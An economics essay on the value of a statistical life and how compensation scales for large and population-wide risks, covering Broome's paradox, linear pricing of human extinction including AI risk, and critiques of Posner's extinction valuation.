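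In the top row, linear multiplication is within 3 percent of the formula for every value of e. For a risk of 1 in 100 with e = 1, it gives less than half of what the person would need to be paid to accept the risk, and more than twice what they would pay to remove a risk of the same size. Linear multiplication therefore understates what people would need to be paid to accept a large risk and overstates what they could pay to remove one.

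Concentrating a danger on fewer people therefore raises the total compensation required. With e = 1, a project that will cause one death on average requires about $10.1 million in compensation if 10,000 people share the risk, $26 million if 100 people share it, and $26 trillion if 10 people do. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that the wealth effect runs in the opposite direction for WTP.

Britain's National Radiological Protection Board reasoned this way about leaks from nuclear plants. For a given number of deaths, it much preferred a risk spread across the country to one concentrated on a plant's neighbors. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) agrees that spreading the risk is fairer but calls the board's reason specious, because the compensation people demand has nothing to do with fairness.

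### Who holds the right

For large risks, whether a project goes ahead can depend on whether the people exposed have the right to refuse. Suppose a project adds a 1-in-100 risk and earns its owner $100,000 for each person exposed. If those people may refuse, each needs $260,000 to accept the risk (with e = 1), which is more than the owner earns, so the project stops. If the owner may go ahead without asking, each person could offer at most about $48,800 to prevent it, which is less than the owner earns, so the project proceeds.

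Economists call this the Scitovsky paradox, in which a move from one situation to another fails the compensation test and so does the move back. Loomes and Sugden (2022) explain in *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety* that analysts can ignore the paradox when a project has little effect on anyone's income, but not when the project must compensate someone for their own death. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the two sums are so close that the difference would change the decision on few projects.

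Surveys show a much wider gap. Across 41 experiments on health and safety, stated WTA averaged 5.1 times stated WTP, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary private goods, according to figures in Hammitt's *Valuing Health Risks*. Gafni and Ravid, in *The Compensating Variation Approach*, attribute such gaps to comparing WTP, which is limited by what people can pay, with WTA, which has no upper limit. That makes sense for large losses, but for small risks the limit hardly matters, and American workers who changed jobs showed no significant gap. Some of the survey gap probably comes from how people answer hypothetical questions, so the ratio of 5.1 does not confirm the $260,000.

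There is also a moral reason to treat the two cases differently. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, argues that taking away a person's chances of survival is different from increasing them. She cites Blumstein's observation that the US Supreme Court has required individualized decisions before the state executes anyone, but has not read the Constitution as guaranteeing government support to a hemophiliac who will die without it. Someone who imposes a risk therefore cannot justify it just by showing that the victims would have paid very little to avoid it, since they may have had very little money.

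### Why no sum may be enough

The $2.6 trillion is so large because money adds very little to the value of being alive in this model. With e = 1 and no concern for heirs, the utility of being alive is proportional to the 165th root of wealth. Doubling someone's wealth therefore makes their life only about 0.4 percent better, which makes up for an equal proportional fall in their chance of survival. An added 1-in-10 risk cuts that chance by about a tenth, from 0.99 to 0.89, so the person would need to double their wealth 25 times to make up for it.

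Such a flat curve makes more sense if we divide the utility of a lifetime, as Linnerooth does, into what a person gets from consumption and a "joy of living" that does not depend on it, such as the pleasure of watching a sunset or simply being alive. If most of the value of a life is of the second kind, someone who accepts a large payment for a risk improves only the smaller part of that value and could lose all of it.

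When e is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling. With e = 2, unlimited wealth would make life only 0.6 percent better than life with $60,000, so no payment can make up for an added risk above about 0.6 percent. With e = 3, the limit is about 0.3 percent. For small risks, the limit is roughly

w0 / [(e − 1) · V0]

Estimates of e fall on both sides of 1. The low estimates from American wage studies imply that a person would accept an extra 1-in-100 risk for less than $200,000. With e = 2 or 3, as studies of one population over time suggest, the same person would refuse any offer.

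The choice of budget matters as much here as it did for WTP. For a person with lifetime wealth of $2 million and e = 1, the compensation is about $103,000 for an added 1-in-100 risk and $1.4 million for 1 in 10, not far above the linear answers. The largest risk someone with the same wealth would accept is about 18 percent if e = 2 and 9.5 percent if e = 3. The 0.6 percent limit therefore applies to someone whose VSL is 167 times their wealth, and it would be wrong to quote it as a general fact about human preferences.

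All these figures for large risks extrapolate far outside the data. Estimates of e compare people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, while the $2.6 trillion figure applies one such estimate to a person who becomes 43 million times richer. Concern for heirs would lower the sums, but with e = 1 the 1-in-10 figure is still about $1 trillion even in Hammitt's limiting case, where money is worth as much to a person dead as alive. The model gives good reason to expect compensation to rise faster than the risk, but the exact sums deserve little trust. How much extinction risk AI-driven growth could justify also depends on whether utility has a ceiling.

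### The largest acceptable risk

The idea that some risks have no price is nearly as old as the VSL. Michael Jones-Lee developed what Loomes and Sugden call the first formal theory of the VSL in his doctoral thesis, and published its core as *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury* (1974). He assumed only that people dislike financial risk, prefer more wealth to less, and prefer life to death at any level of wealth. From these assumptions he showed that WTA for an added risk exceeds WTP for an equal reduction, and that the two converge as the change in risk becomes very small.

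Linnerooth adds that there is probably some risk short of certain death for which no money could compensate a person. She calls it the "maximum-acceptable risk" and refers to later work by Jones-Lee. The limit follows from the expected-utility model. Let U be a person's present expected utility, A the ceiling on the utility of being alive as wealth grows without limit, and D the same ceiling for the utility of leaving money behind. However large the payment, expected utility cannot rise above s·A + (1 − s)·D. The person will refuse every offer if this is below U, so the lowest survival probability they could accept is

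s_min = (U − D) / (A − D)

If money is worthless to the person with $60,000 after death, D is zero. With e = 2, that person already has 99.4 percent of the highest utility that wealth could bring, so s_min is 0.99 × 0.994, or 0.984, which gives the same 0.6 percent limit as before.

The formula also shows when there is no limit. If D exceeds U, the person would rather die and leave a vast fortune than go on living as they are, and would accept even certain death for a large enough sum. If D is zero and the utility of being alive has no ceiling, every risk short of certain death has a price, but the price grows without bound as death becomes certain. Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, credits the economist Theodore Bergstrom with pointing out that people can therefore refuse any sum for their lives and still accept small risks for small sums without contradicting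 themselves.

### Broome's objection to pricing deaths as risks

The calculations so far put a price on a risk before anyone knows who will die. Broome argued in 1978 that this is illegitimate. He considered a project that is certain to immediately kill someone who can leave nothing to heirs. No finite sum would compensate that person, who could not use the money once dead. Almost any project that kills anyone would then fail a compensation test, however much suffering it relieved, and Broome agreed that this cannot be right.

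The economist E. J. Mishan had avoided this result by asking everyone exposed to the risk how much they would accept for their share of it. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* calls the resulting conflict the Broome paradox and gives a long tunnel as an example. Suppose 10,000 people each accept $1,008 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of being killed by the tunnel. The one expected death then costs about $10 million. If the planners knew who would die and asked that person instead, the cost would have no limit, even though the tunnel would kill the same person in both cases.

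Broome's examples show how the method's verdict can depend on not knowing who will die. In one, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box, and the project passes only while the box stays shut. In another, a government must choose between a project that will kill one known person and one that will kill a thousand unknown people, and Mishan's method favors the second. Broome also supposes that people treat a 1-in-10-million chance of death as no chance at all, in which case a country of fifty million could kill five of its citizens at random and record no cost.

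He concluded that a project can be valued correctly only after all its effects are settled, and that money cannot provide that valuation when someone dies. He did not claim that life has infinite value. Perhaps no number of roses would compensate someone for a day of rain, he wrote, but nobody would infer that fine weather is infinitely valuable. A failed compensation test shows only that the gainers cannot fully compensate all the losers, and the project may still be a good one.

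### The replies from consent

Mishan's defense was that "each person knows his own interest best," so if someone accepts a risk for a given sum, the economist has to take that sum as the cost of the risk. Broome answered that people who know only their probability of dying do not know their own interest accurately, because their interest depends on whether they will die.

Another reply is that people should be asked what they would pay before the event, not after it. Linnerooth quotes an early paper on kidney dialysis by Weinstein and colleagues. A patient whose kidneys have failed would pay almost anything for dialysis, but in their view the relevant question is what people who don't yet know whether they will fall ill would pay to have it available. Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin later concluded in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities* (1980) that there is no unique value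 per life saved. The value depends on the initial risk and on whether people are choosing before or after the danger has appeared.

Jones-Lee disputes the premise that money is worthless to the dead. People care about their families and can leave them money, so a payment may be worth something even to someone about to die. Linnerooth accepts this but doubts that the wish to leave money usually outweighs the wish to live, especially for parents who see their duty as more emotional than financial.

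I find the replies based on consent persuasive in the tunnel case if the builder tells the people exposed the odds, asks them and pays them. They know one of them will probably die, and each can reasonably prefer taking the money and a 1-in-10,000 risk to having neither. Broome's standard would overrule that choice because of a fact nobody could have known. The sealed box is different because the government could open it and chooses not to. Consent is also missing whenever the payment is hypothetical, as it usually is in cost-benefit analysis, which requires only that the gainers could compensate the losers. Broome considered this test invalid unless the losers receive the money.

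Linnerooth accepts valuations made before the event only when the risks are small, because money loses its value to people as they become likely to die. Broome makes a similar point in his 2022 lecture, comparing money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length. He argues that the badness of a risk of death is proportional to its probability, even though the compensation people demand is not.

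This idea offers the best defense of linear multiplication. If 10,000 separate 1-in-10,000 risks are as bad as one certain death, and each is worth $1,000, then the death counts as $10 million. Linnerooth shows that a utilitarian could extend the value of small risks to every level of risk in this way. But the $10 million is then an amount of utility, in units of what one more dollar is worth to a person who is fairly safe. It can be used to rank harms, but it is not an amount that the person could pay to avoid death or would accept in exchange for it.

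### When everyone is the victim

Suppose a project might kill everyone alive, with probability p. If p is small, Broome's objection is weaker here than it was for the tunnel. Most likely nobody will die, so there are no people who accept a lower price because they don't know they will be the victims. The risk also falls on everybody equally, so nobody is sacrificed for the benefit of others.

Consent to a risk of extinction is much harder to get, however. A worker who dislikes the tunnel can take another job, and the builder can hire someone who minds the danger less. Nobody can opt out of extinction, so the project would need the agreement of the most reluctant person alive. If that person has $60,000 and e = 2, they will refuse any p above about 0.6 percent, whatever the offer. Adding up everyone's compensation does not solve this problem, because the total is infinite if even one person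 would refuse every sum.

Compensation is also harder to fund when the risk is extinction. People who will use a tunnel can compensate the people it endangers. But when a project endangers everyone, payments between people cancel out, so compensation can come only from the new wealth the project creates. Jones-Lee's point about families does not apply, because extinction leaves no heirs. The assumption that money is worthless after death exaggerates the compensation a parent would demand for an ordinary risk, but it is correct for extinction.

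As p approaches 1, it no longer matters whether people are asked before or after the event what compensation they would accept. Everyone then knows they are going to die, and no sum would compensate them. Adding people to the tunnel project lowers the total compensation for its one expected death, because each person bears a smaller share of the risk. The price each person puts on extinction does not fall as more people are added, because everyone still faces the whole risk.

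## What multiplying by the whole population gives and leaves out

Linear multiplication prices a risk as its probability times the number of people times the VSL. For certain extinction, the probability is 1 and the number of people is everyone alive, about 8.3 billion. At a VSL of $10 million, the total is $83 quadrillion, or $83,000 trillion.

### The total compared with output and wealth

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world to produce a little over $128 trillion of goods and services in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts the fund's October forecast. The $83 quadrillion is about 650 years of that output. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) gives a higher figure for the year, $222.8 trillion, when currencies are converted by what they buy at home instead of at market exchange rates, but the $83 quadrillion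 is still more than 370 years of output at that level.

Household wealth is larger than a year's output, but still far smaller than the total for extinction. The four wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $518 trillion for adults in 56 markets at the end of 2025. UBS estimates that these markets hold over 92 percent of the world's wealth, so households worldwide own at most about $563 trillion. The total for extinction is 147 times that amount.

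The $10 million is an American figure, though, and most people are much poorer than Americans and would give up less money for safety. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman calculated a VSL for each of 189 countries from its income. The values range from $45,000 to $18.3 million. They average $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. These groups have about 0.7, 3.3, 2.9 and 1.4 billion people, respectively. Multiplying each group's average VSL by its population and adding the results gives about $14 quadrillion. High-income countries account for almost two-thirds of that total, with a sixth of the people.

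Economists know less about what people would pay for safety in poorer countries than in rich ones (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe 2019, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*). A common rule of thumb therefore puts a country's VSL at about 160 times its income per head, which is roughly the American ratio. The rule assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi 2018) found an elasticity of about 1.0 in surveys from poorer countries and about 0.55 in those from richer ones, so the assumption fits the poorer countries better. Income per head times population, added up over all countries, is world income, so the rule gives a total of 160 times $128 trillion, or about $20 quadrillion.

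| Value per life | Total | Years of world output | Multiple of household wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone | $83 quadrillion | 650 | 147 |
| 160 times income per head | $20 quadrillion | 160 | 36 |
| Average for each income group | $14 quadrillion | 110 | 25 |

Adjusting for income thus lowers the total by a factor of four to six but leaves it far above world wealth. For the total to equal world wealth of $563 trillion, the VSL would have to be about 4.4 times income per head instead of 160 times. A VSL that low would be less than most workers can expect to earn before they retire. The total exceeds world wealth even without the poorer countries, where the estimates are weakest. At $10 million each, the roughly 340 million Americans alone come to $3.4 quadrillion, six times world wealth.

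### Why the number of people is not the problem

If the same 8.3 billion people instead faced a one-in-a-million chance of dying together, each would pay $10 to remove it at a VSL of $10 million. The total would be $83 billion, less than six hours of world output. Even the poorest could pay a sum scaled to their income. UBS counts 1.62 billion adults with less than $10,000, who own about $2,000 each on average, and the VSL for low-income countries implies a payment of 11 cents. The total adds up payments that people would make, just as Viscusi's adds up $900 from each of 10,000 people.

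Write N for the number of people, w for the wealth of each and p for the extinction risk. The linear bill as a share of everything they own is

(N · p · V) / (N · w) = p · V / w

Population size does not affect whether people can afford the price that linear multiplication gives, because that price and their total wealth both grow in proportion to it. Suppose a village of 100 people has $60,000 each, or $6 million in total. At a VSL of $10 million, linear multiplication prices the removal of a 1 percent risk at $10 million, which is more than they have. Adding more people with the same wealth leaves the ratio of price to wealth unchanged. If the risk is only one in a million, the price is $10 per person, which is trivial for a village or a planet.

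Physicists argued about this multiplication when Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new collider. Some people feared its collisions might produce a "killer strangelet," a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Dar and colleagues argued from the observed rate of supernovae that the chance of this was below 2 in 100 million over ten years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have authorized the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European laboratory that planned similar experiments, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

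At a VSL of $10 million, each person would have paid 20 cents to remove a 2-in-100-million risk of death, and 6 billion people would have paid $1.2 billion. This is not absurd, because a lottery that killed 120 people at random would expose everyone to the same risk, and they would pay the same 20 cents to stop it. Kent stressed that the risk estimate was only an upper bound, and that on the accepted physics the true risk was zero. That is a good reason to doubt the probability, but not to leave the population out of the calculation.

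Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, seem at first to attribute the problem to adding up individual values. They write that the VSL "need not aggregate consistently," because applying it to a whole country can easily give more than the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. Current US figures support this. GDP is $32.6 trillion a year, so 40 years of it are worth about $1.3 quadrillion if growth and discounting cancel out, while the VSL multiplied by the population is $3.4 quadrillion.

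But one person's VSL also exceeds everything that person will ever consume. Martin and Pindyck put average American consumption in 2017 at $41,000 a year, or about $1.6 million over a lifetime. Estimates of the VSL average around seven times lifetime consumption, or $11.2 million. Multiplying both amounts by 340 million leaves the ratio at seven.

### The risk at which the bill equals all wealth

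The last formula also gives the break-even risk, at which the linear bill equals everything people own. It is w/V, wealth divided by the VSL. UBS estimates the average wealth of American adults at $696,277 and the median at $68,998. With a VSL of $10 million, the break-even risk is 7 percent at the average wealth and 0.7 percent at the median.

For the world as a whole, the break-even risk is 0.68 percent, or 1 in 147, which is world wealth of $563 trillion divided by $83 quadrillion. That is almost the same as for the median American, because world wealth comes to about $68,000 a person. The lower totals in the table give break-even risks of 2.7 percent and 4 percent. At $10 million a life, the bill exceeds a single year of world output once the risk is above about 1 in 650.

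Estimates of extinction risk from AI often exceed these thresholds. The economist Charles Jones starts from the same arithmetic in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk implies a payment of $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He treats this as an intuition and builds a separate model to check it.

Linear multiplication overstates what people would pay well before the risk reaches the break-even point. With e = 1, the overstatement is about 5 percent at a tenth of the break-even risk and much larger above that. At $10 million a life and with present wealth as the budget, a tenth of the break-even risk is about 1 in 1,500, so the world can safely use linear multiplication for risks up to that level.

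Counting future earnings raises the break-even risk, as it did for the household with $60,000. Forty years of world output come to about $5 quadrillion, which puts the break-even risk at 6 percent at $10 million a life and 25 percent under the rule of 160 times income. The price that multiplying gives for certain extinction exceeds all of these budgets.

A family can sell its house to another family and spend the money on safety, but if every family tried to sell, there would be nobody to buy. Humanity as a whole can pay for protection only by moving workers, machines and materials from other uses, so the most it can spend in any year is what it produces minus what people need to live on. Private wealth therefore overstates what everyone could pay at once. This doesn't matter when the bill is $83 billion, but it lowers the most the world could spend against a large and immediate danger from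 $563 trillion to less than $128 trillion.

### Whether a loss can be worth more than everything people own

The $83 quadrillion figure could still be a correct measure of the loss even though it exceeds world wealth. People may value their lives more than everything they own, and multiplying a marginal price by a total quantity often gives a sum that nobody could pay. The $563 trillion estimate of world wealth is also such a sum. Statisticians take the prices of the few shares and houses sold on any day and apply them to all the rest. If everyone sold at once, they would get far less than $563 trillion.

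For most goods, multiplying the marginal price by the whole quantity understates what that quantity is worth. A household pays very little for its last gallon of water but would pay a great deal for the first few, so its water bill is much smaller than what it would pay to avoid losing all its water. Survival differs because most people's VSL is many times what they own, so the total at the marginal price is more than they would pay.

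Martin and Pindyck expect that people would pay "much more than the VSL" to avoid certain death. People could not pay that much, though they might well demand it as compensation for accepting certain death.

The reply is sounder if the $83 quadrillion is an amount of utility, equal to 83 quadrillion times the value of one more dollar. (This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, which is untrue of a banker and a subsistence farmer.) But comparing this amount with a cost in ordinary money causes problems. Under the rule of 160 times income, linear multiplication values a program that would remove a 1 percent extinction risk at $205 trillion, or 1.6 years of world output. A government might conclude that the program is well worth spending $120 trillion on this year. That would take nearly everything the world produces in a year, including the money people spend on food,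 and those dollars are worth far more to them than the extra dollar used to measure the VSL.

To compare the two properly, an analyst has to convert the cost into utility as well. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, do this by asking how large a fall in everyone's consumption would be as bad as the deaths. Let d be the share of the population that dies, k the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption, and θ relative risk aversion. The equivalent fall in consumption is

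1 − [1 + (θ − 1) · k · d]^(−1/(θ − 1))

With k = 7 and θ = 2, killing 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in consumption, and killing 10 percent is as bad as a 41 percent fall. Linear multiplication would give 35 and 70 percent. If everyone dies, linear multiplication gives 700 percent, while the formula gives 87.5 percent. For θ = 2, this is the same correction Hall and colleagues applied to COVID-19.

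People could pay the amount the formula gives for extinction, but that does not make the amount right. It implies that an American would be indifferent between dying and living on an eighth of average consumption, about $5,000 a year. Many people in poor countries live on less, and few of them would call that life as bad as death. The formula does worse with θ = 4, which equates death with living on more than a third of normal consumption. Pindyck and Martin themselves observe that most people would far prefer living on a quarter of it to dying. The formula takes a rate that economists measured at tiny risks and uses a single assumed curve to extend it to total loss. The choice of curve determines most of the answer for a catastrophe that kills everybody, but it matters little for one that kills 5 percent, where the answer is 26 percent for θ = 2 and 21 percent for θ = 4.

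The $83 quadrillion is safer to use as a conversion factor. In the EPA's notation, a VSL of $10 million is $10 per micro-risk, which for the whole population comes to $83 billion per one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A government can use this figure to value the removal of a small risk without putting a price on extinction itself.

### Quadrillions in the debate about AI

These large totals have recently entered public argument. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers took up the worry that slowing AI down would put the American economy's huge investment in it at risk. He answered that investors' losses are small next to what AI could bring or destroy, and suggested measuring both the costs and the benefits in "quadrillions or quintillions of dollars." He gave no calculation but thought he could easily reach such figures with a back-of-the-envelope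 one.

Multiplying a VSL of $10 million by the number of people alive gives a total in the quadrillions of dollars. A quintillion is a thousand quadrillion, so reaching it would require a VSL of $120 million or about twelve times as many people as are now alive. The calculation would have to include future generations, which the VSL does not cover, or some other kind of gain or loss.

Wolfers's conclusion about investors requires much less than this. A loss of $1 trillion is about $120 for each person in the world. At $10 million a life, removing an extinction risk of 12 in a million is worth that much. With the lower values for each income group, the risk removed would have to be about 72 in a million. Linear multiplication is accurate for risks this small. If guardrails on AI reduce the risk by more than these amounts, they are worth a trillion dollars of lost investment. The argument then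 depends on how much the guardrails reduce the risk, which can't be determined from the size of the total. The quadrillions of benefits are also a problem, because people that rich would value each extra dollar much less than people do today.

### What individual rates omit when everyone dies together

Even for a small risk, the $10 from each person measures what people would pay to avoid dying while everyone else lives on. Economists estimate the VSL from workers who know that if they die, their families will inherit, their colleagues will keep paying taxes and their children will probably grow up.

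**Heirs and survivors.** The formula for the VSL subtracts the utility of bequests. With nobody left to inherit, there is nothing to subtract, so the VSL should be somewhat higher. If a dollar left to heirs counts for as much as a dollar in hand, an American with the average wealth of $696,000 and a measured VSL of $10 million would have a VSL of about $10.7 million for a danger that spares no one, an increase of 7 percent. For an adult with the median wealth, the increase is under 1 percent. Adding the lost houses and factories separately would mostly count the same loss twice, since most of their value comes from people using them, and that use is already part of what people lose by dying. Even adding all $563 trillion would raise the $83 quadrillion by less than 1 percent.

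**Transfers between people.** One person's survival also affects what others pay and receive. Martin and Pindyck, citing a 1981 article by the economist W. Brian Arthur, note that the VSL ignores these effects, such as the extra work the young must do to support someone who lives to 100. Arthur's correction for them can raise or lower the value of an ordinary safety program. Saving a worker who pays $10,000 a year more in taxes than they receive is worth more to society than the worker's own VSL, and saving a pensioner who receives that $10,000 is worth less. If a program saves both, the payment from one to the other continues. Across a whole population, what some people receive is what others give, so the correction largely cancels out. In this respect, the VSL fits extinction better than it fits a disease of old age.

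**The compensation test.** When a worker dies building a tunnel, its users can still pay the worker's family. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, and if it doesn't happen, nobody has lost anything except some peace of mind. Any compensation must therefore come in advance, as a payment for bearing the risk. That can work for a risk of one in a million, since people will almost certainly be alive to spend the money, but the test has no meaning when extinction is certain. This does not change what people would pay to prevent extinction.

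**Concern for others.** A wage premium reflects a worker's own risk. The same worker would also pay to protect a spouse, a friend or a stranger, but economists have a standard argument against adding these amounts to the total. Someone who cares about a friend's welfare as a whole is glad that the friend is safer but sorry that the friend is poorer. If the friend is already paying as much as the extra safety is worth to them, the two feelings cancel, and counting the concern would make both of them pay too much. The argument fails when people care more about others' safety than about others' money, as many donors and parents seem to, and concern for others then raises the total.

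The $83 quadrillion already includes some of this concern. Roughly a quarter of the world's people are children, who have no money, so their parents would have to pay the $10 counted for each child to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Anything more the parents would pay for them adds to the total. That addition is hard to estimate because a parent who expects to die while their children live on can take comfort in their survival, and no wage study measures what losing that comfort would be worth. Parents would also have to pay it from the same budget they use to protect their own lives. Concern for others can therefore considerably increase what parents would pay to avoid a small risk, but it can add little when avoiding a large risk already takes most of what they have.

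### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Andrew Leigh says in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that these people have the biggest stake in survival but no way to act on it. They cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or compensate the present generation for protecting them, and no market reveals what they would pay.

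The VSL cannot fill this gap, because people who do not exist have no money to give up and no chance of survival to improve. A survey could in principle measure what people now alive would pay, within their budgets, for humanity to continue, but that is a separate quantity that reflects their concern for others.

Whether the missing lives are themselves a loss is an ethical question. Leigh sets out two positions from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and that people who never exist are not harmed by it. The total view also counts all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. Kent, who counted future lives as a separate cost of a collider accident, himself asked "a cost to whom?" He thought that both the potential people and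 their would-be ancestors lose something, but conceded that either answer has problems.

If future lives are counted, the total varies enormously from one reasonable-looking assumption to another. Kent supposed that 10 billion people, each living 100 years, might inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^17 lives, ten million times the present population. At $10 million each, they would come to 10^24 dollars, a million times Wolfers's quintillions. Economists often discount money at 5 percent a year. Kent's population has 100 million births a year, and discounting them at that rate reduces the total to the equivalent of 2 billion lives, or $20 quadrillion, which is 50 million times smaller. Leigh rejects a 5 percent rate for lives because it implies that Christopher Columbus was worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

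A standard economic model does not solve this problem. Martin and Pindyck measure society's welfare by adding up everyone's utility from consumption. At the levels of risk aversion they consider realistic, their utility function takes only negative values, so every additional birth lowers total welfare. To avoid concluding that a deadly catastrophe is good, they assign each death a loss based on the VSL, and they say they have nothing new to contribute on the value of human life. Deaths count as a loss in their model only because of this VSL-based figure, and no such figure exists for people who are never born.

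Kent proposed that people test their own views by asking whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the Earth habitable for the survivors. By linear multiplication, a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity costs $82.2 quadrillion, and killing the last 1 percent as well adds only $830 trillion. People who believe that the last 1 percent makes most of the difference are valuing the future of humanity, and workers' wages do not measure that value.

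## Posner's price for human extinction and the objections to it

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, priced human extinction at $600 trillion in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). That is less than a hundredth of the $83 quadrillion that linear multiplication gives, because Posner valued each life at $50,000 instead of several million dollars. He reasoned that people pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely deaths.

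According to *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005), Posner started from an average VSL of $7 million. He pointed out that the studies behind it cover rich countries and risks larger than most risks of extinction, and he lowered the value to $50,000. He then doubled the 6 billion people alive at the time, as a crude allowance for future generations, and multiplied the resulting 12 billion lives by $50,000 to get $600 trillion. Differences in income explain little of the reduction. In a review of Posner's book, Wiener (2005) suggests a global average of around $1.5 million, 30 times Posner's figure.

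Someone who demands $7,000 to bear a 1-in-1,000 risk of death has a VSL of $7 million. Posner argued that the same person would want far more than a proportional $1.17 million to play one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. He reasoned that if the price per unit of risk rises so steeply for large risks, it may also fall for tiny ones. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, describes the result as a hundredfold cut in the value of life for any probability of death below one in a million.

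### The Brookhaven collider

Posner used the $600 trillion to ask whether Brookhaven's collider was worth running. He assumed that its research would bring benefits of $250 million a year, a number he admitted to plucking out of the air and thought much too generous. Over ten years, discounted at 3 percent, the benefits come to $2.1 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for building and running the machine. That left $400 million to set against the risk of a killer strangelet. Posner put this risk at 1 in 10 million a year, between the figures of two teams of physicists, so its yearly cost was

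(1/10,000,000) × $600 trillion = $60 million

The discounted cost over ten years is about $500 million, so the collider came out $100 million behind.

The $60 million comes to one cent for each of 6 billion people, and half of that cent is for future generations. Posner's price for extinction therefore implies that people value removing a 1-in-10-million risk at half a cent. At a VSL of $5 million, a person would pay 50 cents a year to remove the same risk.

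Small changes to the other numbers reverse the result. Parson shows that if the research is worth $200 million a year, the collider fails the cost-benefit test even without any risk, while using the CERN team's bound on the risk, 1 in 500 million a year, cuts the cost of the risk to $10 million. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, assumed $350 million a year in benefits and $35,000 a life, and turned Posner's loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson forgot to double the population as Posner had, and correcting this lowers the gain to about $940 million. Most of the change comes from the higher research benefits, since $350 million a year with Posner's $50,000 a life would still give a gain of about $800 million.

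Using the usual VSL makes a much larger difference. At $5 million for each of 6 billion people, Posner's 1-in-10-million risk has an expected cost of $3 billion a year, twelve times the benefits he assumed. The collider would then be worth running only if the risk were below about 1 in 640 million a year, and CERN's bound is slightly too high to guarantee that.

### How a smaller disaster came to cost more

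In March 2005 Posner spoke about the book at Resources for the Future, a think tank in Washington. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports that he priced a bioterrorist attack killing 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, including $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The think tank's own account, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), confirms that he discussed bioterrorism but gives no price for an attack. The $600 trillion figure is better supported, since Johnson, Parson, Stone and Wiener all report it from the book.

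| Disaster | Lives counted | Value per life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, by collider or 10-kilometer asteroid | 12 billion | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| 2-kilometer asteroid | 1.5 billion | $2 million | $3 quadrillion |
| Bioterrorist attack on the United States | 100 million | $7 million, plus $3 million for suffering | $1 quadrillion |

By these figures, an attack that kills 100 million people costs more than human extinction. Posner counted 120 times as many lives for extinction, but each life lost in the attack is valued at 200 times as much. The smaller asteroid also costs five times as much as extinction, even though it would leave three-quarters of humanity alive.

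Posner based the value of a life on the probability of the disaster, whereas the VSL depends on each person's own risk of dying. He put the chance of the 2-kilometer impact at 1 in 250,000 a year, which is above the level where his discount begins, so he used $2 million a life. But the impact would kill only one person in four, so each person's risk of dying in it is one in a million a year, right at that level.

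With one value for every life, extinction again counts as a greater loss than the attack. Wiener multiplies $7 million by the 6 billion people then alive and gets $42 quadrillion, 60 times the value of the lives lost in the attack.

According to Wiener, Posner recognized that economic theory does not support the low figure and adopted it to show that precautions are worthwhile even if lives count for very little. That defense works for the collider, which fails a cost-benefit test at $50,000 a life and would fail by more at $5 million. But when disasters are being compared, lowering the value of life for only some of them changes their ranking.

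Posner also used the totals to judge whether governments spend enough. He divided yearly spending on a danger by the loss the danger would cause, which gave the probability that would justify the spending. About $4 million a year went to tracking asteroids. Dividing that by a loss of $3 quadrillion gives a probability of roughly 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability was far higher, at 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

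Parson agrees about asteroids but faults the test, because the right budget depends on how much the next dollar reduces the risk. If each 1 percent increase in spending lowers the probability by a percent, the best amount to spend is

spending = a × probability × loss

Posner's test assumes that a equals 1. If nothing can reduce the risk, a is zero, and the government should spend nothing however large the loss. The test also depends on which spending counts. One objection in the Reason article is that Posner counted only research aimed directly at bioterrorism and left out intelligence work and medical research that would help against it.

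### Whether lives count for less at tiny probabilities

In the standard model, the rate is nearly constant for small risks. With e = 1, Hammitt's person with $60,000 would pay less than 1 percent more per unit of risk to remove a one-in-a-million risk than to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. The rate for accepting added risk falls as the risk shrinks, but also by less than 1 percent over the same range, whereas Posner cuts the rate by 99 percent.

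The analogy with Russian roulette fails because the dead-anyway effect and the wealth effect raise the price of a large risk but barely change the price of a one-in-a-million risk. Parson cites work by Ronald Howard showing that consistent models of choice give a constant value of life once the risk is below about 1 in 1,000.

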